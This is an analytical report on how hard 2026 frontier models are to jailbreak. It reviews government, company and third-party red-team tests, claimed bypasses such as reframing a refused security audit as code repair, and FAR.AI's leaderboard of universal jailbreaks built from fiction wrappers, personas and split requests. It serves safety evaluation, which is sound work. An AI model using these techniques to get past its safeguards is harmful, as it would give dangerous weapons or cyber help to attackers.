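AISI's list of posts up to 25 November 2026 contains no jailbreak test of any model released since September. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before release, but its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examined what the model would do on its own initiative during a cyber evaluation. AISI switched off the cyber classifiers to keep them from interfering, so the test can't show how hard they are to bypass.

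In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published a preliminary joint assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3. It covered the model's cyber capabilities and found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence on jailbreak robustness.

Most of the published evidence about Astra's resistance to jailbreaks therefore comes from OpenAI and the organisations it works with. OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria. Those criteria had changed since the testing of Sol, whose result looks much worse. For Sol, an attack first had to produce prohibited output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI first assessed how much prohibited behaviour an attack unlocked, which for cybersecurity meant testing it on a small set of exploit-writing tasks, and then how much of its skill the model retained. Some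 attacks that would have met the criteria for Sol might therefore not have met those for Astra.

Before the release, OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, even though the private organisations found none that qualified. OpenAI says it added mitigations for the jailbreaks it found. Astra may well be much harder to break than Sol, as its training results suggest. Another series of attacks by AISI, with a published time for each, would test this better than a count of zero under new criteria.

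A jailbreak of one of these models would also be more dangerous. In December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards disabled, took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. No human defenders responded to the attack, some standard protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, a jailbreak that took six hours to find and preserved most of this skill would be cheap compared with hiring people to do the same work.

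### SecureBio's test of biology safeguards

SecureBio, an independent organisation that evaluates biological risks from AI, used an evaluation called BioTIER to test how GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards respond to biology questions. It ran this test after OpenAI gave a limited group of organisations access to Sol in June 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* is mainly about the model's capabilities, which the team measured with OpenAI's content filters turned off.

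BioTIER contains benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts, and tests whether a system refuses the high-risk ones and answers the benign ones. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the benign ones. The best systems refuse over 90% of the high-risk prompts by combining refusal training with safeguards around the model.

SecureBio describes BioTIER as a test of how well a system sorts requests, with no attacker who adapts to refusals. An attacker may not need a jailbreak if the system already answers the prompt. AISI similarly found that some models answered certain malicious requests directly.

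The result looks very different from OpenAI's own figure for its monitor, which flagged 94.8% of high-risk biology cases. This is most likely because SecureBio and OpenAI chose different cases and disagree about which ones are high-risk. The 34% of prompts that Sol didn't refuse therefore includes both safeguard mistakes and requests that OpenAI may have meant to allow. SecureBio also noted that the answers vary a lot in risk, so 34% isn't the share of prompts that produced dangerous help.

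According to OpenAI, Astra failed to refuse 17.1% of the high-risk prompts that SecureBio wanted it to refuse, down from 33.8%, but it refused 4.7% of benign prompts, up from about 1%. Refusing more prompts of every kind would also move both rates in these directions.

The measure d′, from signal detection theory, roughly separates better judgement from greater strictness. It converts the two refusal rates into positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them, which stays the same if only the cut-off for refusing moves. On these figures d′ is about 2.7 for Sol and 2.6 for Astra, which suggests that Astra's safeguards are stricter but no better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones. The calculation relies on strong assumptions about how the prompts are distributed, and rounding in Sol's 99% affects it, so it doesn't rule out a modest improvement. Greater strictness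 may also be the right choice for a more capable model.

SecureBio's capability tests show that refusal training kept Sol from providing help that would be valuable to an attacker. The team gave the launch version of Sol and a version without learned refusals a task about evading the screening of DNA orders. The launch version refused outright, while the version without learned refusals achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded, though its method would be inconvenient in practice.

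### Help that real attackers don't have

AISI's grey-box access to GPT-5.6 included live classifier labels and the exact policy wording, which probably helped it bypass the safeguards faster than a real attacker would. In September 2025, OpenAI described giving AISI even more extensive access for earlier tests of its biology safeguards. OpenAI provided prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off selected mitigations and enforcement so that AISI could test individual parts of the system.

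Live labels that show which layer stopped an attempt can greatly speed up a search. Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, and one variant in ten gets past each. A tester who sees the labels can work on one layer at a time and needs about 30 tries on average (3 × 10), while a tester who learns only that the attempt failed needs about 1,000 (10³). This assumes that the layers fail independently and that solving one doesn't undo another. Real attackers also get some clues even without labels, since a refusal in the model's own words looks different from an answer that stops halfway. The true advantage is probably smaller than 33-fold, but it could still be large.

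Switching off enforcement also helps testers because they can fail hundreds of times without consequences, while a real attacker who did the same might lose their account. Knowing the policy's wording may help too, because a tester who knows exactly where the boundary lies can aim just inside it. An outsider may therefore be very unlikely to think of some of AISI's attacks.

Privileged access helps testers find weaknesses but doesn't create them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's private testers used a connection that behaved like the real product. If AISI's connection did too, a prompt that worked for AISI would also have worked for an ordinary user who couldn't see the labels. This argument is convincing for universal jailbreaks of the complete system, but weaker where the developer has switched off some of the safeguards, since those might have stopped the attack.

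Even if AISI's access made it 30 times faster, an outsider's slower pace wouldn't put a jailbreak out of reach of a motivated public. The six hours for GPT-5.5 would become 180 hours for an equally skilled outsider, or more than a month of full-time work. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge spent about 3,700 hours in one week, roughly 20 times as much. Many of them were presumably less skilled than AISI's experts and duplicated each other's work, so a crowd wouldn't necessarily succeed in a week. But once one person succeeds and shares the jailbreak, others can use it without expertise or privileged access.

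The Astra tests are consistent with access having a large effect on whether testers find jailbreaks. Much of OpenAI's internal testing used Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which OpenAI says made jailbreaks easier to discover. OpenAI's staff found new jailbreaks, while the four private organisations, which had feedback on which stage blocked an attempt, found none that qualified. But OpenAI's staff also ran large automated searches, and OpenAI doesn't say whether their findings would have met the criteria it applied to the private organisations. A cleaner experiment would give two equally skilled teams the same system, withhold the extra information from one, and compare how long they take to find a jailbreak.

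Without such an experiment, even AISI's own results are hard to compare when its access changes. OpenAI called the access it gave private testers of GPT-5.6 "unprecedented". If AISI also had more help with GPT-5.6 than with GPT-5.5, the safeguards could have improved substantially even though jailbreaking them still took a few hours.

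## Bypasses claimed after release, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can attack it, and some people claim within hours, or even minutes, to have broken its safeguards. Because these testers attack the finished product with only ordinary access, a real success is direct evidence of what a criminal could do. But they choose what to publish, and they usually publish far less than AISI or Anthropic's researchers do. In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on a model that Anthropic had released three days earlier, and the government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the jailbreak mattered.

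### Thirty minutes for Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 AIM Intelligence, a Seoul company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, announced that its red team had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes. According to its press release, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), the model gave detailed instructions for making the nerve agent sarin and the smallpox virus. Later in the release, AIM lists anthrax and smallpox instead, and describes the answers as "actionable, step-by-step guidance".

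AIM released no prompts or answers, which is sensible when they concern weapons. It also did not publish how many questions it asked, how many attempts it made or who judged the answers, though it could have done so safely. It named no outside expert who had checked the results, and the wire service that distributed the announcement disclaims responsibility for its accuracy.

AIM sells automated red teaming and real-time guardrails, so an alarming result advertises its products. It also lists OpenAI, an Anthropic competitor, among its partners and clients. None of this makes the claim false. AIM reports nine papers at leading conferences and has a reputation to protect, but it has little commercial reason to announce which models it failed to break.

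The company had earlier claimed to have broken Google's Gemini 3 Pro even faster, in under five minutes. In December 2025, Android Authority, citing South Korea's Maeil Business Newspaper, reported that the model had produced instructions for creating the smallpox virus, guides to making explosives and "code for sarin gas". Sarin is a chemical, so "code" is probably a mistranslation. Gizbot's *Gemini 3 Pro raises safety questions* noted that AIM hadn't published its prompts or full results, so the details couldn't be fully verified.

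AIM described one answer from Gemini in more detail, a slide deck making fun of the model's own failure. Producing such a deck doesn't give anyone dangerous help.

Both claims are still fairly plausible if they mean only that the models produced some forbidden text. AISI had broken some models in half an hour or less. The day before AIM's announcement, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more open to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the models had knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways". That is much less help than step-by-step instructions would give, and AIM has given outsiders no way to tell which it obtained.

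### The refusal figures in the system card

AIM said it succeeded because Opus 4.6 refused only 14% of AI safety research queries, down from about 60%. According to AIM, this change had accidentally created a "near-universal jailbreak vector" across several sensitive topics.

The figures are correct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives refusal rates of around 60% for the earlier Claude 4.5 models and 14% for the new one. But the requests in the test were reasonable ones for help with safety research, such as making an evaluation more realistic so that a model wouldn't recognise it as a test. Each was a single message in a coding setting, with some background on the user and the project. AISI had complained that the older models refused some of its research requests, and Anthropic set out to fix this. The drop therefore measures a reduction in over-refusal, not how Opus 4.6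 responds to someone who asks for a weapon and claims to be doing safety research.

The two may plausibly be connected. Anthropic found that the older models overreacted to wording common in jailbreaks, such as long explanations of why a request is legitimate. If Anthropic made Opus 4.6 react less strongly to such explanations, false ones might work better too.

However, Anthropic also found that users could often get around the old refusals quite easily by rewording the request. An attacker with a cover story about safety research could probably have done the same, so the old refusals can't have given much protection. Opus 4.5, which still had the higher refusal rate, was also among the models that gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in Anthropic's tests. In *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a test of 23 models, Opus 4.6 gave no fully jailbroken response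 to an attack of this general kind.

AIM's prompt may simply have been better. AIM could have checked its explanation by putting the same harmful questions, with the same cover story, to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but it reports no such comparison. It also doesn't say whether the refusal figures led the team to its attack or whether the team noticed them afterwards, while looking for a reason the attack had worked.

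### Two days for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within about 48 hours, a researcher who goes by "Pliny the Liberator" claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese trade press article drawing on an 11 June report by the site GBHackers, describes several AI agents working together to combine familiar attacks, including disguised text and forbidden requests split into innocent-looking pieces. The researcher reported obtaining knowledge useful for exploiting software flaws.

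When a tester splits a request like this, it is hard to tell what the model contributed. Each answer may be one that Anthropic allows the model to give. The user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, and someone who can do that may not need much help. But a second AI model without safeguards could help fit the pieces together, so the method could still be useful to people with less expertise. To judge the claim, an expert would have to compare the assembled result with what the same person could have produced without Fable 5.

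@IT knew of no such comparison. As of 15 June, it also knew of no evidence that anyone had used Fable 5 in a real cyberattack, and Anthropic hadn't responded to the claim in detail. At the end of June, Anthropic said that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor and that nobody had found a universal one, but it didn't discuss this claim separately.

### What Amazon's researchers got the model to do

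Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model. Fable 5's safeguards kept the general public from using those skills, so any reported bypass was bound to cause alarm.

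The most detailed public account of Amazon's tests comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. She says she was the only outside expert to read it (Security Point Break, *Anthropic asked Washington to regulate AI then lost its models*, 2026). Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code containing security flaws, some real and publicly known, others planted for the test. According to Kahn's summary of her review in *‘Fix this code’* (2026), the model refused to check the code for security problems but produced patches when the researchers asked it to repair the code instead. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts that test the patches.

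A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same approach to find flaws. Anthropic also says that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. This is less of a step from repair than it sounds, because a test that proves a patch works usually has to trigger the original flaw. An attacker can therefore use a defender's test as a starting point.

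In describing this result on 12 June, Anthropic referred to "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, says the researchers obtained "information about how to conduct a cyberattack". Both descriptions are defensible, but they suggest very different levels of risk. The researchers knew about the flaws in advance, so the test doesn't show how well Fable 5 finds flaws that nobody knows about. But if the model found the planted flaws, it must have done so by analysing the code, because it couldn't have read about them during training.

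It is still unclear why Amazon ran the tests. The company has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works at the AI security startup Corridor, thinks the tests may have been routine. He told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Amazon hosts Anthropic's models and so shares responsibility for their safety. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that Amazon wouldn't confirm it had tested the model and said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

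### From export controls to redeployment

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the finding with the White House by phone. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

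On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. The government lifted the export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a classifier to block Amazon's technique. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after a suspension of almost three weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls this the first time a government's intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

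The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of the days before the order. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and the administration then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic refused because it considered the finding trivial.

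The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. There was also political hostility. Anthropic was suing the Pentagon at the time, and an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Sacks denied that the order was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government. Because other motives may have contributed, the suspension is poor evidence of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

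### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic judged the bypass by checking whether other models could produce the same results. It reported that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. According to Anthropic, other public models could find the flaws without any bypass, so jailbreaking Fable 5 in this way gave an attacker nothing that a cheaper model wouldn't have provided on request.

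Stamos made the same argument and organised an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). In his view, Mythos stands out because it can work for hours through a codebase as large as the Linux kernel, find many flaws and combine them into a working attack. Amazon didn't claim to have got Fable 5 to do this. Stamos added that if the government applied its standard consistently, it would have to ban most commercial models in the United States.

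Sacks described the jailbreak as a way through the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities. He pointed out that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets someone operate such a weapon is hard to call anything but serious.

This argument has some force because a demonstration shows only the minimum that a bypass can do. Amazon's researchers may have stopped once they had proved their point, while a criminal would have had reason to continue. If the same bypass had also unlocked the long, multi-step attacks that Mythos is good at, Haiku's ability to reproduce the first example would not have shown that the bypass was harmless.

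The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the bypass could have gone further. The best test would be for skilled people to try to extend it to tasks that only Mythos can do, and report how far they got. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it doesn't describe such a test. Moussouris's account makes a large extension seem unlikely, since the researchers obtained ordinary repair work that they had to process further by hand.

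The public evidence better supports Anthropic's reading. Nothing published shows that the bypass let anyone operate a cyberweapon, and the comparison with eight other models is specific enough for others to repeat if they had Amazon's report, which they don't. But much of the evidence comes from Anthropic or from people on its side of the dispute. Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, and she later signed the open letter. Stamos was presumably relying on other people's accounts of the report. Anthropic also says that CAISI, the US government's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's agreement would be the most independent evidence available, but the public knows of it through Anthropic.

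Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that this was a guardrail bypass. She argued that defenders need to be able to ask a model to repair code, and that blocking such requests would only make the model less useful for defence. She was right about that drawback, since the new classifier stops more harmless coding requests, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* also reports. Her denial is less convincing, because Fable 5 refused a request and then did nearly the same work when it was described differently. That is a bypass by Anthropic's own definition, even if the work was harmless.

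Anthropic's wide safety margin contributed to the confusion, because it gave testers more trivial jailbreaks to find. A cautious developer can therefore end up with more reported jailbreaks than a careless one. According to Stamos, GPT-5.5 would have done the same work without refusing, so nobody could have reported a jailbreak.

### A checklist for public claims

Six questions help to judge a claim like these. A tester can answer all of them without publishing anything that would help an attacker.

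1. Did the tester get one forbidden answer, or find a universal jailbreak? A single answer may come from a topic that the developer barely protects. The tester should state how many requests the method worked on, in which fields, and whether it needed changes for each one. AIM's "multiple sensitive topics" could mean three questions or three hundred.

2. Were all the safeguards active? An answer obtained through the ordinary product has at least got past the filters that work in real time. It may not have got past account enforcement, because a ban can come days later. Fable 5 adds a complication. Since its return, it has passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 and notified the user. A tester who overlooks the notice could mistake an answer from Opus for a jailbreak of Fable.

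3. Did an expert judge the output to be correct? Models can produce confident nonsense about virology that a computer security specialist would find alarming. A tester who can't publish the answers can still send them to a qualified reviewer and name that person. Software is easier to check, because anyone competent can run it. Amazon's finding is firmer than AIM's partly for this reason.

4. Does the help go beyond what is freely available? The tester should put the same task to a search engine and to weaker models. The comparison has to cover the most harmful thing the jailbreak can obtain, because the example in the announcement may be much milder. It also matters whether the weaker models needed a jailbreak themselves. If they did, the comparison may show only that several companies have the same problem.

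5. When did the clock start? AIM's 30 minutes could begin with the release of Opus 4.6 or with the team's first attempt. If the team reused an approach it had developed for Gemini 3 Pro, the work on Gemini should count too. For Pliny's claim, 48 hours is the time since launch. Several agents running in parallel could have done far more than 48 hours of work in that time, or the successful attempt could have taken one afternoon.

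6. Did the tester report failed attempts, including failures on other models? Without them, the public sees only the fastest successes. Suppose a typical team needs seven hours to break a model, in the sense that half of all teams would succeed by then, and that success is equally likely at any moment. One team then has about a 5% chance of succeeding within 30 minutes (1 − 0.5^(0.5/7) ≈ 0.048). If 50 teams try independently on launch day, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 92% (1 − 0.952^50 ≈ 0.92). That team could truthfully announce a 30-minute jailbreak of a model that takes most teams many hours. To estimate how hard the model really is to break, we would also need to hear from the other 49.

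## The same attacks run against several models

In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against four leading models and published the failures along with the successes. This avoids two problems with the claims that follow a model's release: testers choose which results to announce, and each team uses its own attacks. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two of the models and none on the other two. One of those two was GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI had jailbroken in every round of its own tests.

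### How FAR.AI built and graded the attacks

Of the 67 building blocks that Timm and colleagues collected, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for example by placing it in a piece of fiction. Another 21 add support, such as a persona or a claim of authority, 17 change the form of the text, and six are follow-up messages. A program generated 1,000 random combinations. One experienced red-teamer then wrote another 500, favouring blocks that usually work but not tailoring the combinations to any particular model.

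The team tried these attacks on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the requests in each field were technical ones with little or no legitimate use, which outside specialists reviewed. The other half were less technical but openly malicious. Without a jailbreak, the models almost never answered, even when the team repeated each request ten times. xAI's Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests at least once, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

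Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested in three stages. In each field, a combination first had to succeed on half of a sample of eight requests, then on half of another 24. The team tested the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 requests and counted those that reached the 75% threshold in at least one field as universal.

An automated grader counted a jailbreak attempt as successful if the answer complied with the request, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked the grader by labelling 600 answers by hand, and its labels matched theirs 89% of the time. The grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successful and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so FAR.AI's totals are probably too low.

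These misses can keep an effective jailbreak below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. If the grader missed 23.6% of successes for every attack, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% (0.9 × 0.764). In biology the grader missed a third of successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average. The true miss rate probably varies a lot between attacks, and ten expert-guided combinations did pass the threshold in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence of robustness than finding none in cybersecurity, where the grader missed only 11% of successes.

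The grader's misses probably don't explain why FAR.AI found nothing on Fable 5 and Sol. The hand-labelled answers included 100 from Claude Opus 4.7 and 100 from GPT-5.5, and after a second review the labellers found that none of these were successful jailbreaks. But the labellers weren't weapons experts. They judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to assess, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

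### Hundreds of universal jailbreaks, or none

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The red-teamer's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. Someone with this much experience would usually find a universal jailbreak for Grok within one or two combinations, without reacting to the model's responses. The expert-guided jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more fields.

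Random and expert-guided attacks tended to succeed on the same pairs of model and field. For Grok and Gemini, the rankings of the ten pairs by each method's success closely matched (Spearman's ρ = 0.93). Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than uncovering new ones. The overlap is partly to be expected, since both searches used the same 67 building blocks.

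The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol are quite impressive given how easily the other two models were jailbroken. FAR.AI also screened Fable and Sol at a medium reasoning level, and Grok and Gemini at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this slightly favoured the attacker against Fable and Sol. No attack was universal against the preceding models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, either.

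FAR.AI's cost estimates list no universal jailbreak in biology, even for the two weaker models. When the team sent biology requests without any jailbreak, Google's system rejected at least 97% of them before Gemini generated an answer, and xAI's rejected more than 80%. Neither system rejected any cybersecurity requests at that stage. The grader's misses in biology may have hidden a few jailbreaks, but the likelier explanation is that both companies had put separate filters on biology and not on cybersecurity. This fits AISI's finding that companies concentrate their safeguards on biological misuse.

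A system can also resist jailbreaks without a filter that blocks most requests before the model answers. Sol's system rejected under 3% of the chemical requests at that stage, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for chemical weapons on Sol. Its refusal training, or the checks on its answers, must have stopped the attacks.

### How much a jailbreak costs

FAR.AI's headline cost for a model is the amount the team spent on random attacks against it, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, reports an average of $24 for Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity alone. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and a count of 63 may include many small variations on the same idea.

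Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost to an attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker tests combinations from the pool in random order, trying each on eight requests and dropping it if fewer than four succeed. A combination that passes gets a longer test, for a total of 103 requests, enough to be fairly confident that it is universal.

The expected cost is roughly the price per request times the average number of requests per combination times the number of combinations the attacker has to try. Suppose one combination in ten passes the short test and one in 16 is universal. The attacker sends an average of 17.5 requests per combination (8 + 0.1 × 95), and about 280 before finding a universal jailbreak. At 50 cents a request, that costs about $140.

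FAR.AI then raises the estimate if the successful jailbreaks share many building blocks, on the reasoning that ten variants of one idea give an attacker fewer separate ways to bypass the safeguards than ten different ideas. This correction is debatable, because someone drawing at random from FAR.AI's own pool would find ten working combinations equally easily whether or not they were similar. The correction makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might lack the one idea that works.

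Leaving out biology, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 for chemical weapons and $206 for cyberattacks by this method. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the range is $307 to $581. The models rank in the same order by the cost of a first success as by average cost, but the order of the fields changes. Cybersecurity was Grok's cheapest field by average cost, but it is the most expensive of these four by the cost of a first success. The leaderboard is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for identifying the field in which a given model is weakest.

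When no combination works, the formula would give an infinite cost, so the team calculates a lower bound. If a test of this size produced more than three universal jailbreaks on average, the chance of finding none would be below 5% (e^−3 ≈ 0.05). The team therefore calculates the cost as if three had worked, which gives about $14,200. This bound depends heavily on how much FAR.AI tested. If the team had tried twice as many combinations without success, the bound would have roughly doubled for the same model. The bound is also the same for Fable 5, Sol and the biology results of the other two models, so it can't be used to rank them.

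The launch post describes the gap between the strongest and weakest models as more than a hundredfold. Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives about 245, but this compares a lower bound on the cost of a first success with an average cost per success. Using the cost of a first success for both models, the gap for Grok is still at least 69-fold in cybersecurity and 139-fold in chemical weapons.

The launch post also says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every field FAR.AI tested. This is a broader claim than the technical report makes. The report counts attacks that are universal within a single field, and it records none for Grok 4.5 in biology.

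All these costs cover only the use of the models by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the work of building the tools and the risk that the developer bans the account. They may be too high for a skilled attacker, because they come from random search. They are much more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published its ranking with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires that nobody can reliably get operational help with these weapons or with cyberattacks using a known or easily found version of the jailbreaks in FAR.AI's collection. Its first version covers only static attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 clearly fell short of the standard.

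FAR.AI recommends monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and its activations, filtering inputs and outputs separately, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing attacks in combination. These recommendations are meant to set a minimum standard using defences that other companies already run. Monitoring the reasoning could be particularly useful against disguised answers, because the model may plan an answer in plain language before writing it in code.

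Failing this standard is much more informative than passing it. The developer of a model that fails can't reasonably blame a clever new attack, because the attacks are mostly public and competitors have stopped them. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the collection. FAR.AI acknowledges this and describes the ranking as a floor.

The standard also sets no limit on over-refusal. Fable 5's system rejected all 360 harmful requests before the model answered, but a system that rejected every question about chemistry would do equally well. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a similar harmless one and reports how often a model refuses the harmless version. Adding such pairs to FAR.AI's tests would show how much usefulness each developer gave up for its result. Anthropic had widened Fable 5's cybersecurity blocking only two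 weeks before FAR.AI tested it, and the change also blocked some harmless coding requests.

### Other rankings and newer models

The August update from the security company F5 (2026) agrees with FAR.AI on the strongest and weakest models, ranking Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last. All four companies have released newer models since July, so some of the differences may have changed, and FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard as new models come out. F5's later *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third. F5 uses different attacks from FAR.AI and sells security products, so this is only a hint that xAI has caught up, but it is a good reason not to apply FAR.AI's July results to xAI's current models.

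A ranking can also depend on whether the attacker adapts. The networking company Cisco, which also sells AI security products, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks over several turns. Giving attackers several turns raised their success rate from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4. The two models were almost equally robust to single prompts, but attacks over several turns succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4.

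On some models, attacks over several turns succeeded less often than single prompts. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high success rate for single prompts but the lowest of all 15 models, about 8%, for multi-turn attacks. If the longer attacks had begun with the same prompts and continued, they would have succeeded at least as often, since extra turns can't undo a success. Cisco's two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns, and adaptation may not explain all of the increase on other models. Still, the changes are large enough that it is risky to infer a model's resistance to adaptive attackers from a static test.

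Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a comparison the company launched in December 2026, offers similar evidence. iAfrica reports that it found safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. The article gives no rates or model names, so the finding could apply to a few models or to nearly all of them. The finding matters because companies have worked hardest on their safeguards in these fields, and because a test that sends each request only once would miss the effect.

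### What the models have in common

People often describe jailbreaks as an industry-wide weakness. This could mean that every model can be broken, that the same attack breaks many models, or that models break for the same underlying reason. The evidence for these three claims differs a lot.

There is strong evidence that testers can break every model in some way. By the end of 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it attacked. In Gray Swan's much larger public competition in spring 2025, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records system (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). Every model eventually failed in every way the participants tested.

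However, the competition set a low bar for breaking a model. Each model faced about 80,000 attempts on average, and one success was enough. Many of the forbidden actions, such as leaking a customer's data, were far less dangerous than helping with a weapon. The competition also mixed jailbreaks with indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material the model reads. These worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in conversation. The competition therefore supports the claim that every model can be broken, but it doesn't show that each one has an easily found universal jailbreak.

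Gray Swan has since run the competition repeatedly with a focus on indirect prompt injection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds up to August 2026. In an early round, 464 participants broke all 13 models they attacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On every model, successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate as attempts increased. If each model had only a few weaknesses, successes should have slowed as participants ran out of new attacks. But the count excluded only exact duplicates, so rewording one successful attack many times would also have kept the rate up.

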